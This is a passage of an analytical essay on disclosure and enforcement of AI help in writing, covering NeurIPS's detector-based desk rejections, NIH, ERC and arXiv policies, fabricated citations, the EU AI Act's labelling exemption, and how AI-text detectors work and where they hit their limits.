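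Next, she asks a model for the best objection to her comment. The output is that hospitals might use the extra time to hide their mistakes, and she adds this objection and a reply in her own words. None of the model's wording appears in her text, so an exemption for writing help is irrelevant. Both threshold tests favor disclosure, because she used AI deliberately and got a new idea that became part of her case. The case would be less clear if she had asked only for grammar corrections and the output had included the objection anyway. She wouldn't have used the tool to find objections, but she would have chosen to adopt this one. It makes sense to count that choice as deliberate use, since otherwise an author could avoid disclosure by never asking for ideas.

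Turning ten bullet points into three pages is an easier case in theory. Hosseini and colleagues place expansion outside writing assistance, the ACL's test covers new text, and Resnik and Hosseini's test covers new discussion. The writer is the person most likely to disagree, since she can truthfully say that every bullet point was hers. But three pages need reasons, examples and connections that ten bullet points don't contain, and she may not recognise how many came from the model. Computer scientists might not correct her, since they rated drafting at only about 2.95.

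Finally, the polishing edit that turns her "might have blamed" into "would have blamed" affects the content, so it may be substantial, although she didn't intend it. If she misses the change, a rule requiring disclosure of every use does no better than a threshold, because she will declare polishing and readers will wrongly assume the claim is as she drafted it. If she catches it, she can restore "might" and has nothing substantive left to declare. She needs to compare the two versions, and Hosseini and colleagues expect authors to check revised text for accuracy.

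### Who decides what counts as substantive

The main objection to the threshold view is that in all of these cases the writer judges her own use of AI, nobody checks her judgment, and she has an interest in calling the use minor. This is a problem even if she is honest. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe Skulmowski's theory that people overestimate their own ability when AI makes a task feel easier, and lose sight of what it contributed, as they might with a ghostwriter. Such an author could sincerely report that the model had only helped with the wording.

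The wording of policies makes her job harder. Matsubara points out that many journals require disclosure when authors use AI to "revise, or edit" but not to check grammar, and that the difference is unclear. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), based on interviews with editors of health education journals, advises, "When in doubt, disclose". Under that rule, scrupulous authors would declare nearly everything because they are often in doubt, while confident authors would declare little.

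*Undeclared AI-assisted academic writing as a form of research misconduct* takes the simpler position that authors should declare all AI use. It keeps Resnik and Hosseini's category of substantial use, but makes it the higher of two levels of declaration.

Defenders of a threshold reply that nobody can check a blanket declaration either. Hosseini and colleagues go further and call an unenforceable mandate superfluous. But that argument would count equally against compulsory disclosure of substantive help, which they support. Hosseini's 2026 paper with Resnik and Pennock gives a better answer while defending the rule that only people can be authors. It points out that journals could never reliably detect ghost authorship, yet nobody concluded that it was acceptable.

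The defenders are right that dishonest authors can lie as easily under either rule. But honest authors are more likely to make the misjudgment Skulmowski describes if they are asked whether a model's contribution was substantial rather than whether they used one. If evidence of AI use turns up later, an author who denied using it has made a false statement, while one who thought the use insubstantial can say that she read the rule differently.

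Publishers can reduce the problem by deciding more cases in advance. Under a list of tasks like Mohapatra and Pruthi's, an author who had a model propose her hypothesis would have to declare it even if she thought the help was minor. But Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents also cared about how closely the author supervised the AI, and only the author can report that.

Earp and colleagues support a form in which every author chooses one of three answers: no generative AI, AI only for copyediting text that a person drafted, or substantive use, which the author then describes. Only substantive use needs a description, but every author must answer, so one who uses AI to expand notes and calls it "copyediting" has made a false statement that a journal can act on. Second-language writers lose some privacy unless the journal hides the answers during review.

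## The view that some texts must be written by people

Some editors and funders think that people should write certain texts themselves, and that disclosure doesn't make up for it when they don't. They would reject such a text even if its author had ticked "substantive use" on that form and described what the model did, which is all the first two views require of her.

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, adopted such a rule for its 2026 Position Paper Track, which takes papers that argue for a view. The rule was a polishing-only policy, which lets AI improve a text's wording but not supply its content. Authors could use AI in their research, but they had to write the paper themselves and use AI in the writing only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". When they submitted, they had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The track's chairs,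 Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, explained their reasons for the rule when NeurIPS (2026) announced how they had enforced it.

### The case for human-written argument

The chairs worry most that authors will submit AI-written arguments and leave the checking to reviewers. A model can produce a fluent argument in minutes, but a reviewer may need hours to check whether it is sound. The chairs add that AI text is often slick but can stray far from what the author meant, and that even when the text is good, readers can't tell who deserves the credit.

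These worries are more serious for position papers than for most research, because a position paper offers little besides its argument. If a model garbles the description of an experiment, someone can still go back to the data.

Only the effort of checking seems to require a ban, though. Disclosure would deal with credit, since an author who says a model proposed her argument isn't claiming it as her own. She can catch drift by comparing the text with her notes. The chairs grant that a careful author could verify every line and use the model only to rephrase her ideas. But reviewers can't distinguish her paper from one whose author did neither, and the chairs thought they couldn't rely on declarations because too many submissions broke the rule.

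On this reasoning, people also write careless papers without AI, but the labour of writing limits how many they submit. A ban restores some of that limit, but it also restricts authors who would have used AI carefully. The chairs accept this because they think the research community gains nothing when an author delegates the final writing to a model.

### Confidentiality and judgment in grant review

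Confidentiality gives funders a separate reason to keep AI out of reviews. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, forbids its grant reviewers to use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. In *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), the agency reasoned that a reviewer has to give an AI tool detailed information about an application to get a critique, and that nobody can guarantee where the tool will send or keep that information. Reviewers sign an agreement not to upload any content or original concepts from an application. NIH may make exceptions for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility.

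Confidentiality is a strong but narrow reason to require human writing. It doesn't apply to authors, who may show their own work to anyone, and it is much weaker if the model runs on the reviewer's own computer. A contract can also protect confidentiality. The NeurIPS chairs cited confidentiality when they told reviewers not to write reviews with AI, yet they ran the submissions through a detection company's software under an agreement that the company would keep no data.

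The European Research Council's (ERC) second principle is that reviewers may not delegate the evaluation itself, even to a private model. Under its guidelines for reviewers, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), a reviewer may not ask a model to summarize a proposal so that she doesn't have to read it, to write a first draft for her to edit, or to check whether her review misses anything important, because deciding what is important is her job.

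An ERC reviewer may have a model polish or translate her review, as long as she gives it no personal information and no part of the proposal. She may also have a secure local model expand her bullet points into paragraphs if this adds no new judgments, although the ERC prefers the bullet points. The ERC therefore wants a person to do the judging but is fairly relaxed about who writes the sentences. The NeurIPS chairs are stricter about prose, and consider it a clear breach if a model writes a passage from an author's one-sentence plan, even though the thesis is the author's own.

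### Limits on applications and preprints

NIH also restricts how grant applicants use AI. Under a policy that took effect for applications due on 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) does not regard an application as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the federal Office of Research Integrity, disallow costs, or suspend or end the grant.

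The policy doesn't define "substantially developed". In a reminder the following May, NIH (2026) said that researchers can use AI to edit or polish text where the relevant policies allow it, and advised them to describe clearly how they used it. An applicant who followed that advice after heavy AI drafting would give NIH evidence for rejecting her application.

The same policy limits each lead researcher to six applications a year. NIH had evidence that AI tools had helped some researchers submit more than 40 in a single round. Unlike the rule on AI development, the cap works even if nobody can detect AI use.

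arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, relies mainly on limits of this sort. In autumn 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Its staff said that they were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and in a statement quoted by 404 Media described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder noted that arXiv had never officially accepted either type of paper, though moderators had let some in at their discretion, and that ordinary research papers were unaffected.

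This rule excludes position papers that people wrote unaided as well as generated ones. It also makes a rejection elsewhere matter more, because if NeurIPS rejects a position paper, its author can't post it in that section until another venue accepts it.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv went further and limited every submitter, in every field, to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that before AI, people could produce papers only so fast, and moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded that pace. arXiv received 40,363 submissions that September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

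The scientist Prachee Avasthi objected the next day that the cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. Avasthi (2026) also disclosed that, to produce her post, she "ranted to Claude", had it organise her grievances and ideas, then argued with it and revised the draft where she disagreed. The NeurIPS chairs would probably have rejected a position paper written that way. But readers of the post know how she made it, and they can judge her argument without knowing which sentences are hers.

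arXiv itself doesn't forbid AI writing. It asks authors to report significant use and holds them responsible for everything in the paper. It does suspend authors for a year if a paper contains what its scientific director, in an interview with CERN Courier (2026), called "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples include a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. An author who generates a paper and checks it properly risks nothing under this rule.

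### How NeurIPS enforced its rule

The NeurIPS chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector, to work out how authors had written their papers. By default, Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags, so a paper can score 100% and still contain many sentences that a person wrote.

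Of the 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and ran Pangram on papers from other venues. These included another NeurIPS track, for data sets and evaluations, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers.

| Papers | Scoring 50% or more | Scoring 90% or more | Scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
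| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS data sets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS data sets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022, which predate ChatGPT, reached 50%. This is good evidence that Pangram doesn't misclassify ordinary academic argument as AI text. The 2025 FAccT figures are less useful for comparison with NeurIPS, because they cover accepted papers while the NeurIPS figures cover submissions, including weak ones. The two NeurIPS tracks make a fairer comparison, and in 2026 position papers were about 13 times as likely as data set papers to score 100%.

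The chairs then considered whether long windows exaggerated the amount of AI text. Suppose a 6,000-word paper is split into 20 windows of 300 words, and a model wrote 100 words in each. If that is enough for Pangram to flag every window, the paper scores 100%. The same paper could score as little as 33% if it were split into 60 windows of 100 words. When the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

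Part of that fall probably came from AI text that Pangram now missed, since a short window gives a detector less text to analyze. The chairs tested this on ten papers generated by ChatGPT. All ten scored 100% with the default windows. With 100-word windows they averaged 91%, and three fell below 90%. With 50-word windows the average was 61.8%. The chairs chose 100 words, accepting that they would miss some generated papers in order to make fewer false accusations.

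They combined the new scores with other evidence to decide what to do with each paper.

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Desk rejection |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another desk rejection | 79 | Desk rejection |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had not used AI, or declared nothing | 22 | Desk rejection |
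| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Desk rejection unless the authors proved compliance |

The first three groups total 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and their authors had no ordinary right of appeal. Even with the shorter windows, 62.3% of submissions had at least half their windows flagged, but the chairs were lenient here and let about 300 of these papers go on to review.

For many of those authors, their own declarations affected the outcome. A paper could score 75% and remain under consideration if its author admitted using AI, but it was rejected at 50% if the author denied using AI or said nothing. This gave authors a rare practical reason to disclose. But the rule was also harshest on authors who truthfully reported using no AI and whose papers Pangram wrongly flagged.

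### Writing records as proof

Authors had until 15 June 2026 to produce a writing record for each of the 123 borderline papers. They had to give the chairs a link to an online copy of the paper with its version history and identify three versions: one from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's most substantive edits, and the paper as submitted. They then had to show that the AI's edits had added no new substantive content, and use their own later edits to prove they had checked the result. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence if authors could justify it.

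The burden of proof therefore fell on the authors. The chairs argued that people who use AI extensively but responsibly often look just like people who break the rule, and that the research community shouldn't have to do the work of telling them apart. It is fair to ask authors for evidence that only they have, but less fair to do so without warning. The track's policy had required a statement and an attestation but hadn't told authors to save their drafts.

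A good record can settle questions the finished text leaves open. If the hospital manager had kept one, the agency could see that her notes included "maybe two-stage deadline?" before the model wrote anything, and that the clause about day three and the wrong component appeared only afterwards. The agency could then ask her whether that clause was true.

However, a version history shows when text entered a document but not where it came from. An author could get her whole argument from a chatbot, type it in by hand and label the result her pre-AI version. She could also have a model write a series of plausible rough drafts, though that takes more effort than pasting in a finished paper.

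Honest authors can fail the test too. Someone who checks every line of the AI's edits and finds nothing wrong will make no further changes, so she will have no evidence that she checked them. An author who used no AI has no before and after versions to identify. She can offer a history of gradual drafting instead, unless she worked offline and kept saving over the same file.

The chairs don't appear to have published how many authors appealed or how many succeeded. These numbers would be useful, because each successful appeal would mean the chairs accepted that a paper scoring above 80% had still complied with the rule.

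### The dispute over the detector

One author whose paper the chairs rejected then ran Pangram on papers the chairs had written. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, those papers scored between 24% and 69%. The author offered the scores as a reason not to treat a Pangram score as proof, and didn't accuse the chairs of using AI. None of these scores alone would have led to rejection. But if the author's scores are comparable with those the chairs used, the 50% rule would have applied to a paper at 69% if its authors had declared that they used no AI.

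Critics also object that Pangram is closed-source, as Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reported. Authors can see the score but not how the software reached it, which leaves them little to rebut. The chairs answered that they had tested the tool themselves. They took a 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, alter it in ways ranging from proofreading to complete rewriting. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible versions and none of the permissible ones. It never flagged a passage in which the model wrote only the last 20% or less.

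The chairs acknowledged that ten passages are very few. If a detector makes no mistakes in ten trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The thresholds gave authors more protection than this figure suggests, because Pangram had to flag most of a paper's windows, and scattered errors would rarely add up to 80%. But errors with a common cause might reach that level. If an author had a model line-edit every paragraph in the same heavy-handed way and Pangram misclassified one, it could well misclassify the rest.

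The chairs also relied on audits that found Pangram's false positive rate, the share of compliant texts it wrongly flags, to be below 0.1%. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives the company's own figure as roughly 1 in 10,000. At 0.1%, Pangram would wrongly flag about one of the 969 submissions. But the policy allowed people to polish their writing with a model, so these rates are reassuring only if the audits included plenty of human text polished this way.

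The hardest part of the process to defend is that 178 papers had no appeal. A year earlier, the track's organisers had considered building a public appeals process, according to an update from NeurIPS. In 2026, the chairs defended the process by saying they had set conservative thresholds and looked at supporting evidence. For the group of 79, though, that evidence could be a co-author's other rejected paper. Two papers could each score 85%, and only one set of authors would get to show their drafts. The chairs' figures make it very likely that many authors broke the rule, but are much weaker evidence against any individual author.

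### Would the argument work for public comments?

A government agency that receives AI-written comments has the reviewers' problem on a larger scale, but the chairs' solution would suit it badly. Authors have no right to a place at NeurIPS and can submit elsewhere, but the hospital manager has a right to comment, and only one agency is deciding on the 72-hour deadline. If the agency rejected her comment because a model had expanded her notes, it would lose her account of the nine-day investigation, the information it most needed.

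In rulemaking, readers may gain a lot when an author delegates the writing, because AI help can bring in evidence from people who would otherwise never have written, such as a nurse who isn't confident in English or a shop owner who can't afford a lawyer. The chairs could also argue that readers gain nothing from delegation, but that may not hold for rulemaking. The people who benefit from this help are also the least likely to have a version history, and demanding one would put many of them off. A cap on comments per person would be less intrusive, but it wouldn't stop someone who files under other people's names.

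The ERC's principle fits public comments better than the NeurIPS rule does. It would let the manager get as much help with her sentences as she liked, as long as the experience and the opinion were her own. The agency couldn't confirm this from the text, but it could call her and ask about the nine days.

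## The view that responsibility for content is enough

Some institutions and scholars ask only who is responsible for the result, whereas even the ERC's principle depends on who did the thinking. In their view, if the hospital manager has confirmed the nine days and signed the comment, she needn't explain where the sentences came from, or even who thought of the two-stage deadline.

On this view, a claim is true or false whoever phrased it. The engineer either needed nine days or he didn't, and the agency can hold the manager to what she signed. An institution that wants reliable texts should therefore punish false content and ignore how the text was written. It needs no detector, because it checks the claims rather than the prose. Honest writers also lose nothing by admitting to AI help, because nobody asks about it.

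### Who holds the view

In scholarship, arXiv comes close to this view. In a post from May reproduced by FlowingData (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that under its code of conduct everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". But arXiv also asks for disclosure of significant AI use, so it doesn't rely on responsibility alone.

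In administrative law, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023) argued that using a tool to compose a comment is "not inherently a problem". An agency can answer the significant issues in a comment whoever wrote it. Jensen's *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* drew on interviews with rulemakers at six federal agencies and summed up their similar attitude with the maxim "Comments are not votes." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's online commenting tips advise that "one well supported comment is often more influential than a thousand form letters", and the Environmental Protection Agency gives the public much the same advice.

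US courts apply part of the same principle, since neither the federal rule on expert witnesses nor perjury law depends on who drafted the sentences.

### Punishing fabricated references

The view is easiest to apply to fabricated references. A citation to a work that doesn't exist is wrong whether a person or a model invented it, and an editor can check whether the work exists without knowing how the paper was written.

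In 2026, the program chairs of the Association for Computational Linguistics' main conference rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted. Their statement said that final checks had found citations to non-existent literature in these papers. An automated system flagged possible problems, and senior organisers then reviewed every flagged citation. The chairs applied the same rule to human and AI errors. The association's executive later decided that the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

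arXiv's one-year suspension is a heavier penalty for a narrower offence. When it ends, according to CERN Courier, authors can ask for reinstatement. arXiv then requires some of them to submit work that has already passed peer review, and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. It usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, as long as they agreed to be listed. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban, Times Higher Education reported in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but warned that arXiv might be unable to police it at scale.

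Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, an analysis for *Nature*, found that publishers' responses vary widely.

| Institution | Response to a fabricated reference in a submission |
|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | Rejection, even after acceptance |
| arXiv | One-year suspension if the authors clearly didn't check AI output |
| ICLR 2026 | Rejection |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejection, with no resubmission |
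| Springer Nature | Withdrawal of the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | Rejection, or revision if the conclusions stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | Possibly a request to clarify, for minor issues |

The same analysis estimated how many fabricated references get into print. *Nature* worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software, on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers in 2025, including books and conference papers. The software looked for each cited work and gave every publication a risk score, based partly on the kinds of citation error it had found in 20,000 AI-generated papers. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist, cleared 22, and couldn't settle the other 13.

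That is about 1.6% of the sample. If the same rate held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The true rate is probably higher, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications as having some risk of fabricated references, and nobody checked those by hand.

The problem is worse in computational linguistics. Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one hallucinated reference. According to *Nature*, the share of affected papers rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

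Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a much larger audit, reported in a letter to *The Lancet*, in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues screened nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These rates are lower than *Nature*'s estimate, probably in large part because the fields and methods differ, so the exact rate is less certain than the increase.

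Publishers have acted on few of these papers. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of them, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. Even a complaint from a well-placed victim may achieve little. In November 2025 a Springer Nature journal published a paper that credited a co-founder of Retraction Watch with a *Nature* article that doesn't exist. Retraction Watch reported in *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) that the journal still hadn't updated the paper a year later.

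### What one false reference proves

In his post, Dietterich justified arXiv's ban by saying that readers can't trust anything in a paper whose authors clearly didn't check a model's output. Others doubt that a single hallucinated reference can prove that. A post on the Columbia University statistics blog, *Machine learning research is not serious research and therefore hallucinated references are not necessarily a big deal* (2026), asked whether conferences should retract such papers or let authors correct them. It quoted a NeurIPS board statement as a sign that the conference's leaders were unsure.

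Errors can get past authors who check their references. Topaz told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview in Chinese, that he began the audit after using a chatbot to polish a commentary of his own. He knew that models invent references and had checked all of his, but a journal editor found one that the chatbot had added. *Nature* describes a dentistry paper for which researchers used ChatGPT to look for relevant literature. One of them said that they had verified its suggestions and that a corrupted citation got in during drafting without affecting the conclusions. The journal corrected the paper.

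So an author may have checked the references and still missed a fabricated one. Several in the same paper would be much stronger evidence of neglect. But authors can be held responsible for content without proof of neglect. The ACL chairs could reject a paper for false references, whatever its authors had done to prevent them. Suspending every co-author for a year needs more justification, and arXiv provides some of it by requiring incontrovertible evidence.

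This way of catching careless authors may not last. The headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If models stop inventing references, editors will lose the easiest way to tell that nobody checked a paper, and any remaining errors will be harder to find.

### The exception in Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

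The European Union has written a version of this view into law. Article 50(4) of its AI Act requires organisations and people who use AI professionally to label AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

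In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interpreted "public interest" broadly enough to include politics, public health, consumer safety and science. Private correspondence and a consultant's advice to a client don't count as published. Reviewers must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies.

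Suppose the manager's hospital were in France and posted her fully generated comment on its website. The comment would need a label if she had only corrected the commas, but not if she had confirmed every fact with the engineer and the hospital took editorial responsibility.

The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026, without delay. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a grace period until 2 December covered only AI companies' separate duty to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

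In June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice that organisations can use to show that they comply. Signatories without an established editorial process must identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but they don't have to document the review of each text. The code had around 190 signatories by 31 July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026).

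Because checked text is exempt, readers could reasonably take the label to mean that nobody checked, although the code presents the label as information about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness. Readers also can't tell whether an unlabelled text involved no AI, passed a proper review, or came from a publisher who broke the rule. The exemption depends on honesty about reviewing, just as a disclosure statement depends on honesty about AI use. It at least gives readers someone to complain to, because under the guidelines publishers should make contact details for the responsible person or office easy to find.

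### Readers who rely on the author's judgment

Punishing false content only works if someone finds it. A doctor who follows a clinical guideline is unlikely to look up the papers behind it, and guidelines often draw on review articles. The Decoder reported that review articles in Topaz's audit had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

Some texts contain little that anyone could prove false. A peer reviewer who writes that an experiment is too small to support its conclusion is offering a judgment, and the editor asked her because he trusts her judgment. If a model supplied the opinion and she agreed after a glance, every sentence may be defensible, but the editor still hasn't got her own assessment, which is what he asked for.

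Defenders can answer that anyone who signs a judgment vouches that they have considered it and must be able to defend it. This answer works well in court, where the other side's lawyer can cross-examine an expert, but is less helpful to an editor with dozens of reviews to read. The answer also gives up part of the original position, because a duty to have thought about the question is a duty about how the text came to be written.

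### A flood of true comments

Suppose an advocacy group has 10,000 supporters, and a model uses the same facts to write each of them a different comment on a proposed rule. Jensen reports that current chatbots need only a couple of minutes to produce that many unique comments. The supporters all agree to send theirs, though few have given the rule much thought. The facts in the comments are all accurate, but the agency may believe that 10,000 people cared enough to write.

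Defenders of this view can reply with the regulators' maxim that comments aren't votes. If so, 10,000 versions of one argument raise one issue, and the agency has to answer it only once. The view would still condemn comments filed under the names of people who never agreed to them, because the attribution is itself a false claim.

However, while the maxim describes how agencies are supposed to decide, Jensen's interviews also revealed that political appointees and elected officials ask for the numbers, and some scholars think they should. A commentary in The Regulatory Review, *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, argues that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously. An agency that followed this advice would need to know whether the preferences were real, which it couldn't learn by checking the facts in the comments.

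Technical limits do little to stop a campaign that spreads its comments over time. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, in 2023 an organisation could file up to 500 comments an hour through Regulations.gov's bulk channel with one access key, and could hold two keys. With two keys, it could file 10,000 comments in ten hours, and comment periods usually last at least 30 days.

### When checking costs more than writing

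The most serious practical objection is that a model can produce claims far faster than people can check them. Even references, which are among the easiest claims to check, take a lot of work. Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. An editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references, after checking suspicious ones manually. Checking an argument takes longer, which is why the NeurIPS chairs wanted people to write their own position papers.

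Agencies are in a harder position than journals, because they can't reject a comment for wasting their time. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warns that varied AI comments will strain the software agencies use to group similar ones, and that this could appeal to advocates who want to slow a rule down. Those advocates could do so without making any false claims.

Institutions that can check only a few texts can try to deter violations in the rest with heavy penalties, but the penalty has to grow as the chance of punishment falls. At the time of Topaz's audit, publishers had acted on 1.6% of papers with fabricated references. If that share never rose, the penalty would have to be more than 60 times what an author gained by not checking her references. The eventual share should be higher, because many of the papers were recent and publishers act slowly. Even so, a correction published two years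 later is too weak a penalty to deter many authors.

Defenders have a better reply for references, which is to make them easier to check. Authors can already use free software to look up their references before submitting a paper, and Topaz wants journals to run such checks before peer review. Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that its software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers already catch many of them. These tools can check whether a cited paper exists, but not whether the argument that cites it is good.

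Agencies have also begun to use AI to process public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses them with a generative model, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ). In the same article, former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI's help. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog raises a more basic worry, that an agency using AI could follow the required procedure and still defeat the purpose of asking the public. In Jensen's experiments with mock rulemakings, people trusted agencies more when an employee took part in evaluating the comments than when AI did it alone.

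## Can AI help be detected in a single text?

An institution that bans AI, allows it only for polishing, or wants to catch false declarations has to judge how one author wrote one text. This is harder than estimating how much AI writing a thousand texts contain, because misjudging one text barely changes the estimate but can ruin the author's reputation.

Detectors now catch most fully generated English prose and almost never flag prose that people wrote unaided. They are much less reliable on text that a person wrote and AI polished.

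### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model calculates how probable each word was, given the words before it. After "Our one engineer covers three", it might give "sites" a probability of 20% and "counties" 2%. Models tend to pick probable words, so a text full of them looks generated. LogLikelihood, one such detector, scores a text on these probabilities alone. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words with others that a model could have chosen in the same places, and Binoculars compares the scores from two models. The user sets a threshold, and the detector flags every text whose score falls on the AI side of it.

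Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples. Their developers collect human texts, have language models write counterparts, and train a program to tell the two apart. Pangram and GPTZero work this way and label a text as human, mixed or AI.

EditLens, which Pangram sells as version 3.0 of its detector, estimates how heavily a model has edited a text. Its training data pairs human originals with AI-edited versions. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) describes how each pair is scored. Software converts both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the distance between the lists. A distance below 0.03 scores 0, and one above 0.15 scores 1. Scores rise evenly between those points, so 0.09 scores 0.5. EditLens is trained to predict this score from the edited version alone, since an editor or agency rarely has the original.

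In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) estimate AI editing word by word. They lined up each original text with its edited version and marked every word as kept, substituted or inserted. They then trained a program on these examples to predict whether a model had edited each word of a new text, and how much. For the whole text, the program calculates the share of words edited (the scope) and the average size of the edits (the intensity). Multiplying the two gives the total amount of editing.

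Suppose a model lightly rephrases half the words in the hospital manager's comment. The scope might be 0.5 and the intensity 0.4, which multiply to a total of 0.2. If the model leaves her sentences alone and inserts the clause about the wrong component, the scope is about 0.2 and the intensity 1, again for a total of 0.2. A polishing-only rule permits the rephrasing but forbids the new claim, so a detector that reports only the total can't be used to enforce it.

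MixDetect reports scope and intensity separately, so it could in principle distinguish these cases. But its scores for single words are too weak to use as evidence. It scores an edited word higher than an unedited one 88.5% of the time. It also measures the size of a change, not its importance, so turning "might have blamed" into "would have blamed" would probably count as a tiny edit.

General-purpose chatbots have recently caught up with specialised tools. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, tested models on 36,427 documents with a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully generated texts, as did the specialised detector Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people, and Pangram flagged none. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had scored 55% on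 a smaller sample, where guessing would score 50%. An editor who asks a chatbot whether AI wrote a review may now get a good answer, though two years ago it would have been almost worthless.

She may also learn the identity of a writer who was meant to stay anonymous. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews from a 2020 conference, working from the text alone.

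### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to any detector, however good:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen AI-written text than to a randomly chosen human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

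The total variation distance (TV) measures how much AI and human writing differ. For any collection of possible texts, such as all reviews that call a paper "well motivated", models produce a text from it with some frequency, and people do so with another. TV is the largest difference between these two frequencies across all such collections. It is 0 if models and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

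The texts a detector flags are one such collection, so the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can flag at most 21% of AI texts.

The formula adds up this maximum over all possible false positive rates. With a TV of 0.2, the best possible catch rate rises from 20% to 100% as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 80%, then stays there. The area under the rising part is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the area under the flat part is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The total is 0.68, which matches the formula (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02) and means that even an ideal detector would rank the AI text above the human one only about two times in three.

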